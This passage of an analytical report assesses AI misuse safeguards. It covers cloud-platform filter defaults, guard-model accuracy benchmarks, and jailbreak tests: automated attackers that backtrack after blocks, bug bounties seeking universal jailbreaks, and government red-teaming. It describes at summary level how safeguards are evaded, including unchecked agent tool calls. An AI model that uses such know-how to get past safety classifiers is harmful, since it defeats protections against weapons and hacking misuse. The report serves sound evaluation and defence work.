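| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology | Block, with possible ban | OpenAI, which planned a looser version for vetted users |
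| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Hacking | Move suspicious users to a weaker model | OpenAI, for vetted users |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Hacking | Block where OpenAI keeps no data; elsewhere, monitor and act against accounts | OpenAI, for vetted users |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, for vetted users (hacking and biology only) |
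| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Hacking | Slow, pause or stop the task | OpenAI, for vetted users |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Hacking, most biology research | Fallback to Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology | Anthropic, for vetted users |

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in what traffic they can check later. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and equally capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. This lets it search for attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that judges one exchange at a time could miss. Where OpenAI has agreed to keep no data, it has to detect misuse as it happens.

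### Google's built-in protections

It is harder to tell what Google runs. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections in all Gemini models against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These protections, which could be classifiers, apply to every prompt and response, and customers cannot change or disable them.

But Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists only child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information as targets of the filters that customers can't configure. Gemini's protection against hacking and weapons could therefore come partly or wholly from the model's training. The documentation is good evidence that Google enforces some filters on every customer, but it doesn't show that Gemini has blocking classifiers for biology and hacking like those on Claude and ChatGPT.

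### Filters on cloud platforms

Many companies build their products on models they rent from a cloud platform. The platforms sell filters along with the models, and so do some other software companies. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and Snowflake both offer filters based on Llama Guard.

| Service | What it covers | Default | Response to a flag | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
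| Microsoft Azure content filters | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm | On, at medium severity | Block | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft Azure jailbreak filter | Jailbreak attempts by the user | On | Block or label | Any customer |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, attacks on the model's instructions, topics the customer defines | Off until the customer creates a guardrail | Block; can also mask personal data | The customer |
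| Gemini's adjustable filters | Harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Block above a threshold the customer picks | Any customer |
| Gemini's built-in protections | Severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | On | Block | No customer |
| Cloudflare Guardrails | 13 of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories | Off until the customer enables it | Flag or block, as the customer chooses | Any customer |
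| Snowflake Cortex Guard | Violent crime, hate, sexual content, self-harm and more | Off until the developer adds a setting | Replace the answer with a notice | The developer |
| Downloaded guard models | Depends on the model; 14 categories in Llama Guard 4 | Off until a developer connects the model | Whatever the developer programs | The developer |

Microsoft keeps more control than the others. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can raise or lower the thresholds, but the loosest setting still blocks high-severity content. A customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or have them label content without blocking it. Only "managed" customers can apply for approval, and Microsoft is not accepting new managed customers. But any customer can turn off the jailbreak filter, and the filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents is off by default.

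Microsoft applies these defaults to OpenAI's models and to models from other developers that it runs for its customers. Some model types have no filtering, and audio models are also an exception.

A customer can have Azure's filters on and still leave much of an AI agent's work unchecked. According to Microsoft, an agent's own guardrail replaces the one on the underlying model. If a developer sets a strict violence filter on the model and a loose one on the agent, only the loose one applies. The developer must also turn on scanning of the agent's exchanges with outside tools. If the agent's guardrail covers only the user's message and the final answer, a harmful instruction can reach a tool unchecked. OpenAI's biology monitor for ChatGPT agent, by contrast, always scans tool calls.

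On Amazon Bedrock, customers do most of the setup for misuse filtering. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* how a customer creates a guardrail, sets a strength for each category and gives the guardrail's identifier and version when calling a model. If a developer forgets the identifier, the guardrail may not run. Large organisations can reduce this risk with a feature that enforces guardrails across several accounts. Customers can also send text to a guardrail without using a Bedrock model, so a count of guardrail checks would not show what share of Bedrock's model traffic is filtered.

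Google's adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. One code sample in Google Cloud's documentation still lists medium-level blocking as the default, apparently a leftover from older models. The "off" setting returns no scores, so a developer who keeps the default has no record of what the filters would have caught. Another setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts access to it. Google also doesn't update the adjustable filters for models it has already released.

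Two customers who block at "medium" may be blocking different things, because Azure's levels measure how severe content is, while the Gemini API's levels measure how likely it is to be unsafe. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might get a higher probability score than one about a robot slashing someone, even though the slashing is more severe. Google Cloud's own version of the API uses both measures by default, while its web console uses only probability. A statistic that combined "medium" settings across these services would have no clear meaning.

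None of Azure's four default categories specifically covers biology or hacking. Bedrock customers can block either subject, but they have to define it as a forbidden topic themselves. The platforms' general filters therefore cannot replace the specialised classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run, even where the filters are on by default.

### Guard models inside other products

Llama Guard is easy to obtain. Microsoft lists version 3 in its model catalogue, and Meta included that version by default in the Llama 3.1 sample systems it publishes for developers to build on, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Developers can still remove the guard model or run Llama 3.1 without the sample systems.

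Companies have disclosed that a few commercial products run on Llama Guard. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* identifies the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the model behind its Guardrails feature, which checks traffic between an app and the AI model it uses. Customers choose whether to ignore, flag or block each category of content, and can choose differently for prompts and answers. If a customer has set any category to "block" and the classifier fails to respond, Cloudflare blocks the request rather than letting it through unchecked.

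Cloudflare still used Llama Guard 3 in August 2026, 16 months after Meta released version 4. Snowflake built Cortex Guard on the even older Llama Guard 2. A test of the newest guard model may therefore be a poor measure of the filters in products people use.

Snowflake's filter, Cortex Guard, is off by default, but a developer can switch it on just by adding "guardrails: true" to a request. Snowflake then screens the model's answers.

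A filter can pass through several companies before it reaches a user. UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) announced a preview of a harmful-content guardrail for AI agents that customers build with UiPath's automation software. The guardrail uses Microsoft's content safety service, and the UiPath customer has to enable it. Microsoft could count the requests it receives from UiPath, but an employee who uses one of these agents might have no way to know whether it has a filter.

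Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian), NVIDIA (Nemotron safety models), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard) also publish guard models. As with Llama Guard, whoever runs a copy decides whether it blocks or only logs, and can switch it off. Publishing a guard model does not show that any product uses it. There is indirect evidence of use for gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI describes the model in the second stage of GPT-5.4 Thinking's hacking monitor as similar to it.

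### What uptake figures can show

Readers can learn from product documentation that a filter exists and what its default setting is, but not how many conversations pass through it. The usual measures of adoption don't measure that either.

The download count for a guard model does not measure how widely the model is used. One copy may serve a product with ten million users, while an automated test system may download the same file every night for a project that never launches. Cloudflare's customers use Llama Guard without downloading it. A rising count is reasonable evidence of growing interest among developers, but it does not show how many of them turned the model on, which categories they kept or whether a flag blocks anything.

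Researchers can survey companies about their guardrails directly, but the answers depend on what respondents count as a guardrail. Some will count an instruction telling the chatbot to be polite. Others may not know that Azure already filters their traffic. Most surveys also report the share of companies that use guardrails, which can be very different from the share of conversations that are filtered. If nine companies each handled 1,000 conversations a day and ran a guard model, and a tenth handled 91,000 and ran none, a survey would show 90% adoption even though the guard models checked only 9% of the conversations. Researchers would learn more by asking each company what share of its traffic it filters, in which categories, and how it responds to a flag.

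The platforms are much better placed to measure use. Microsoft approves each customer who turns the main filters off, so it could publish how many there are. AWS could report the share of Bedrock requests that pass through a guardrail, and Google could do the same for Gemini's adjustable filters. Cloudflare could report how many of its customers chose "block" over "flag". Their product documentation covers the settings but not these figures. Meta couldn't produce a full count for Llama Guard, because downloaded copies run on other companies' machines.

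Anthropic and OpenAI have given some figures for their own products, mostly as proportions. OpenAI's biology monitor covers 100% of ChatGPT agent's traffic. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That gives an upper limit on how often users met a fallback, but without the total number of sessions, nobody outside the company can work out how many people were affected. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A drop from 4% of requests to 1.8% would fit that figure, as would a drop from 1% to 0.45%.

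## Automated tests of classifier accuracy and robustness

In an automated test, researchers run a fixed or machine-generated set of prompts through a classifier and count the errors. Accuracy tests use text that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Robustness tests use prompts designed to get past the safeguards.

Researchers usually report accuracy as an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and R is recall. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers, and it is high only when both parts are high. Precision depends on the base rate, so an F1 score does not carry over from a test to a product. Suppose a guard model has 65% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If half the test items are harmful, 93% of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.76. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, only about one flag in 7,700 is correct.

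### Llama Guard's original results

Inan and colleagues tested the first version of Llama Guard, which is now three generations behind the latest. They scored it by the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On the part of Meta's labelled data held back for testing, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for requests and 0.953 for answers. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764 on the same requests. On OpenAI's own test set of 1,680 prompts, OpenAI's service scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847. Both did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real exchanges between users and chatbots, where Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588.

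Each system did best on its own developer's test because the labels in a test set follow one organisation's rules. A guard model that applies different rules loses points wherever the two sets of rules disagree, even if it applies its own perfectly. For example, OpenAI's service had no category for illegal weapons, and it scored 0.035 on Meta's weapons requests. Two organisations can also share a category but define it differently. Llama Guard had a further advantage on Meta's test because its training and test data came from one collection, with the same kinds of prompts and the same labellers. Its score of 0.945 is therefore a best case, for an operator whose rules and users resemble Meta's data.

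An operator can narrow the gap by editing the template. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.837 without adaptation and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the template. Adding a few examples per category raised the score to 0.872, higher than OpenAI's own service scored. Further training also helped, and Llama Guard needed only a fifth of ToxicChat's training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

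### Newer guard models

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares 14 guard models and settings on six public sets of English requests. The table gives some of the F1 scores it reports, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI's set | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 99.5 | 76.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.3 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 98.0 | 72.4 |
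| ShieldGemma (27B) | 72.9 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 84.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 99.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 97.4 | 84.3 |

Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3 on all six test sets, though it also handles images, which these tests don't cover. *RealGuard* (2026) also reports that Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than Llama Guard 3, and that it caught 63.6% of the requests and 52.5% of the answers labelled harmful.

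The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model, run once with a strict setting that flags borderline content and once with a loose setting that allows it. The strict setting scores 15 points higher than the loose one on Aegis and 12 points lower on OpenAI's set, because the people who labelled the two sets treated borderline content differently. The two settings' averages are almost equal, so they give an operator no reason to prefer either setting.

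gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in list of harms to test because it applies whatever policy the operator writes. *AprielGuard* (2025) therefore tested it with its own list of harms and its own policy prompt. A score from such a test depends partly on how well the testers wrote the policy, so another team could get a different result from the same model.

Accuracy also varies by language. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard on English data and warned that they could not guarantee its performance in other languages. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, compares classifiers in English and five other languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points below the paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard in English, and the gap was larger in the other languages. But Llama Guard 4 also had the fewest false alarms, flagging 6.8% of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard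 and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Some of its deficit may therefore come from a high threshold for flagging content.

Training data may explain some of the rest. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard, about 85 times as many as it lists for the first Llama Guard.

Most of these comparisons come from teams presenting their own guard models, and OpenGuardrails' model has the highest average in OpenGuardrails' table. The scores in different papers also aren't always independent measurements. The scores for ShieldGemma and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) match those in OpenGuardrails to the decimal on all six test sets the papers share. *HaloGuard 2.0* credits Qwen's report for some of its other figures, so the two papers probably copied these scores from the same source.

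Hu (2026), who had no guard model to promote, took about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public benchmarks for *Safety-Flag* and ran four guard models on six of the seven. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. It missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories. ShieldGemma might be adequate for a company that needs only those four types covered, but it would not be for one that expects it to stop everything harmful.

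Some public test sets are also so easy that mediocre classifiers score about as well as good ones. On SimpleSafetyTests, four of the five rows in the table score above 97. Wu and Wei found that on several public datasets a probe came close to a perfect score after training on just 32 labelled examples, and that the words alone were often enough to identify the correct label. For their own tests, they wrote pairs of requests that differ in only a few words. For example, one request asks which printer makes passable banknotes, and its harmless counterpart asks the same about stage money. A classifier that reacts to suspicious vocabulary will get one of the two wrong.

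### General-purpose models used as classifiers

A developer without a guard model can prompt an ordinary language model to classify content instead. Hu tested six such models, all with downloadable weights. On average they flagged 32.9% of the harmless items, more than any of the four guard models did. The six varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 is a retrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the retraining evidently makes a large difference.

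These models can also be sensitive to trivial details of the instructions. Hu asked each model to answer "A" for flag and "B" for don't flag, then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 cases, the swap changed a model from mostly flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse.

A model's confidence can still help select items for human review. Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 17.3% on all items, but it fell to 8.4% when Hu set aside the half on which the model was least confident, as if for human review. A busy product could not have people review half of all messages, but the same approach could work with a much smaller share.

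*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested two commercial models as classifiers for a medical chatbot. The test used 464 prompts labelled harmful, in five categories including misdiagnosis and health misinformation, and 100 harmless prompts. Each model had to assign every prompt to one of the five categories or to "benign".

| Model used as classifier | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
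|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.86% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.4% | 45% |

In a million exchanges of which 10 are harmful, a 16% false positive rate would produce about 160,000 false flags and a 45% rate about 450,000, compared with at most 10 correct flags. No company could have people review that many flagged exchanges, and blocking them would ruin the product.

False-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests written to look unsafe. If 1% of a chatbot's traffic resembled XSTest and the rest never set off the classifier, the two models would raise about 1,600 and 4,500 false flags per million exchanges. Those figures are still about three and nine times the 500 flags per million that Constitutional Classifiers++ raised on real Claude traffic. The 1% is a guess, and a benchmark of borderline prompts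 can't show how common such prompts are in real traffic.

Sheoran and Hao take the 45% to mean that the classifier would wrongly flag nearly half of safe patient queries. But the XSTest prompts are not patient queries, and the study's labels could count errors on real ones as correct. One of its "harmful" prompts is from a person with blurred vision and a headache who asks what they have. It is labeled harmful because a chatbot might offer a bad diagnosis, but an honest patient could easily send the same message. GPT-4.1-mini flagged every prompt in the misdiagnosis category, which counts as a perfect result in the study but in a clinic's chatbot could mean flagging everyone who describes a symptom.

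GPT-4.1-mini performed very differently in Hu's test, where it flagged only 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones. Hu used different instructions and a broader mix of prompts. A model's error rate therefore applies only to the instructions and test set used, and a developer who changes either needs to measure again.

Imprecise classifiers can still help if the response to a flag is mild. Sheoran and Hao attached a warning to flagged messages instead of blocking them. The warning named the suspected category and told the chatbot, also GPT-4.1-mini, how to behave. An automated attacker then tried to get unsafe answers from the chatbot over four turns. On the fourth turn, 78.8% of the chatbot's answers were unsafe without warnings, compared with 26.6% with them. By then the classifier identified the right category only 48.5% of the time, but it labeled only 1.5% of the harmful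 messages benign, so nearly all of them carried some warning.

### Constitutional classifiers and machine-written jailbreaks

In 2025, Anthropic tested the robustness of its constitutional classifiers with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. These included many of the attacks that worked best on language models at the time, and others aimed specifically at classifiers. According to Anthropic's announcement, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

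This is strong evidence that the classifiers stopped attacks that got past the model's trained refusals, because Anthropic ran the same prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. Anthropic had filled the test with strong attacks, so the 86% does not describe how Claude normally handled dangerous questions. The classifiers were trained on known jailbreak styles, so their training data probably included prompts similar to many of those in the test, and an unfamiliar technique might succeed more than 4.4% of the time.

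A real attacker can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 16 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Attempts are not independent, because a technique that fails once will often keep failing, but attackers can also learn from refusals, which a test with a fixed list of prompts doesn't account for. However, each success gets an answer to only one prompt. The test did not look for a universal jailbreak that would work for a whole weapons project. Participants in Anthropic's public contest later that month looked for one, and one entry succeeded.

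### Automated attackers against Fable 5

The system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals as the attacker. The attacker reacts to refusals and has up to 400 turns to make the target model complete a short hacking task. If a classifier blocks it, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5, each with its normal safeguards.

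Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do, so when the attacker failed with the more capable Fable 5, the safeguards were the likely reason. However, the models differ as well as their classifiers, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed. According to Anthropic's launch post, most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking. Some only involved encrypting files on a remote server, which system administrators do for good reasons, so the attacker's 5% success rate may not represent much danger. The 95% failure rate is also weak evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a long attack on a defended network. At launch, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

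An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic does not name the partner or report the number of requests, which is needed to judge how low the true success rate is. After zero successes in 300 independent tries, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Public jailbreaks are also the ones a developer is most likely to have trained against. Outsiders soon reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained another classifier to block it.

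Anthropic also tested the classifiers on undisguised hacking. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. They flagged runs after 27 turns on average, so in a live product the model might already have done some of the work.

The system card for Fable 5.1 has a newer version of the 400-turn test, with two tasks removed, seven added and eight runs for each model. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It also reports that the new classifiers "fully saturate" its test of recall on harmful hacking requests, so the test can no longer reveal improvements. Gray Swan, a security company, wrote its own tasks, and its automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

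*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the broadest test from outside Anthropic, which covers much more than hacking. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to fraud. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges classified the answer as harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
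|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Strongest adaptive attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The adaptive attack succeeded against Fable 5 more than 100 times as often as the fixed disguises did. A test using only fixed disguises would have made the model look almost unbreakable. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, but Franco tested it later and with a different attacking model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

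Franco's rates do not separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, but the results by category hint that the classifiers helped. On hacking requests, which Fable 5's classifiers target, the strongest attack succeeded 0.6% of the time against Fable 5 and 11.4% against Opus 4.8. On hate speech and similar content, which Anthropic does not list among the targets of Fable 5's new classifiers, the rate was about 8% for both models.

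Fable 5 also returned no answer to 44% of the prompts in the two types of attack tested on all three models. Among the prompts it answered, the strongest attack succeeded 9.7% of the time, nearly the same as the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply gives an attacker nothing, so it is fair to count it as a successful defence. But Franco sent only harmful requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

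## Human attempts to break deployed classifiers

A developer can keep improving a classifier's scores on automated tests without making it harder for people to fool. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this and recommend regular red teaming by humans as well. Anthropic and OpenAI run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Government institutes have their own testers.

Participants in Anthropic's bounties have spent thousands of hours trying to break its classifiers and have rarely found a universal jailbreak. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

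### Anthropic's first bounty and its public challenge

In 2024, Anthropic invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. According to Anthropic, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none succeeded. To count as active, a participant had to send at least 15 queries and trigger the classifiers at least three times.

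The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. An overcautious classifier is harder to jailbreak, so the result doesn't show how robust a usable one would be. Anthropic reduced the refusals and then, from 3 to 10 February 2025, let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This test had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

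The challenge drew 13,960 people, and 339 of them got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the attack for some of the other questions. The other two entrants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

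An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards to decide whether it was detailed enough. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions and that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Most affected users had submitted again, so grading errors probably did not cause many successes to be missed.

### Later versions of the classifiers

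Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on four versions of the system, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants again tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of key details. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced more than five passing answers.

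| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

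The system in the first row has the same design as the one in the public challenge. The people who found the four attacks that passed all eight questions estimated that each took 27 hours on average. In its shorter announcement of the new classifiers, Anthropic mentions only the one universal jailbreak from the public challenge, which makes the older design look more robust than it was.

Anthropic's figure of 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak (exactly 1,736) comes from the last row. The only high-risk vulnerability in that test took 30 hours to find.

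The rates fall from row to row, but most are based on only a few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as easy to break as the cascade before it, participants would find an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about half the time. The bounty therefore gives little evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust. There is better evidence that switching to exchange classifiers did, because the three newer systems together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the oldest one. Participants also had more help in the last two tests, because Cunningham and colleagues gave them sample questions with the grading criteria.

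Participants in Anthropic's bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Testing the safeguards against hacking

Anthropic ran another external bounty before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to its account of the model's cybersecurity classifiers. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's launch post does not give the number of participants, the prize or the tasks, so this result is harder to interpret than the earlier ones. Outside red-teaming organisations had not found a universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks either, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

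Since July 2026, security researchers have also been able to report hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5 through an ongoing programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform (Anthropic).

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired outside testers and published more detail. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible narrow breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one of these was defensive work that its policy allows. Six of the other ten produced no working attack. The remaining four did, but only because the testers also used a weaker AI model, which supplied the critical steps.

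Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results without Fable 5.1. If so, the four breaks gave the testers almost no uplift. However, Anthropic does not report a comparison in which the testers attempted the same four tasks with only a less capable model.

Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

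### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI has run private biology bounties since 2025. In *Testing universal jailbreaks for biorisks in ChatGPT Agent*, it offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts.

OpenAI offered the same prizes for GPT-5, with testing from 16 September 2025, and required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation (OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). For GPT-5.5, it cut the questions to five and limited the test to the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

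In *Bio Bug Bounty* (July 2026), OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but did not report whether anyone had won an earlier prize. The increase might mean that nobody had, but OpenAI may also have wanted to attract more experienced people. Participants can't say publicly whether anyone won, because they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. For GPT-5.5, the agreement covered prompts, outputs, findings and communications, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026).

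The public can't use OpenAI's jailbreak bounties to judge how robust its classifiers are, because OpenAI hasn't published the number of participants, their hours or their successes. OpenAI has a good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but it could publish these figures, as Anthropic has, without describing any attack. OpenAI's general safety bounty doesn't provide this information either, because it excludes jailbreaks.

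### What government testers found

AISI works with AI developers to attack their safeguards, and reports the weaknesses it finds so that the developers can fix them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) says that AISI's team found a number of attacks on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Government testers therefore broke through safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, two of the products in OpenAI's bounties, whether or not the bounty participants did.

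AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the forbidden information they extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. AISI's list of publications showed no second edition in late November 2026. After the report, AISI made partial progress toward a jailbreak of Fable 5, but Anthropic does not say whether AISI later completed it.

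AISI compared two systems, which it does not name, released six months apart, and found that the newer one took roughly 40 times as much effort to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the older system to answer questions about biological misuse. The newer system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

AISI links this progress to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, better safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Greater general capability does not seem to be the main cause. In a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. This makes it more likely that developers' deliberate work on safeguards caused the improvement, but it doesn't separate the effect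 of classifiers from that of training.

The improvement was also uneven. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, as one would expect given that most classifiers in 2025 covered weapons and little else. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

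Companies still differed in 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to pay to reliably get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. It reports that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, whereas Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Strong safeguards on some products may therefore only move misuse to products with weaker ones.

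Government testers have advantages that other attackers lack. Anthropic gave testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, direct access to classifier scores. An ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked a request, but a tester with the score also learns how close the request came to getting through. Anthropic's staff were also in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. AISI's results are therefore best read as evidence of what skilled, well-informed people can do, which is more than most criminals could manage. Researchers have also succeeded with automated attacks on deployed classifiers, including one that AISI announced in February 2026.

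### Hours as a measure of robustness

Davies calls the time needed to jailbreak a system a "pretty rough metric". It depends partly on what the attacker already knows. An expert jailbroke the older system in AISI's comparison in 10 minutes because a suitable attack was already public. Without it, the same expert might have needed hours to break the same safeguards.

Davies says that AISI's team has developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. If a team takes 7 hours to break one system in 2025 and 7 hours to break another in 2026, the second system is probably stronger, because the team has had another year to learn.

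Researchers also count hours in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total of 1,736 from server logs, which record when participants sent requests but not how long they spent thinking or reading. The figure of 30 hours for the one high-risk vulnerability came from the person who found it. Participants averaged 114 attempts per hour across the estimated total, so they probably used scripts for much of the testing. As scripts and AI assistants improve, an attacker can do more in an hour.

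The largest difference is between testers. AISI's expert needed a little over 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak in the newer system, while participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty spent 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding one. The systems and rules differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but at the expert's rate the participants would have found about 400. Either the prototype was vastly stronger than the system AISI tested, or an informed expert achieves far more per hour than a typical participant, or both.

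### What a null result shows

When nobody finds a universal jailbreak, it is still possible to calculate how common successes could be. Suppose that participants find them at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

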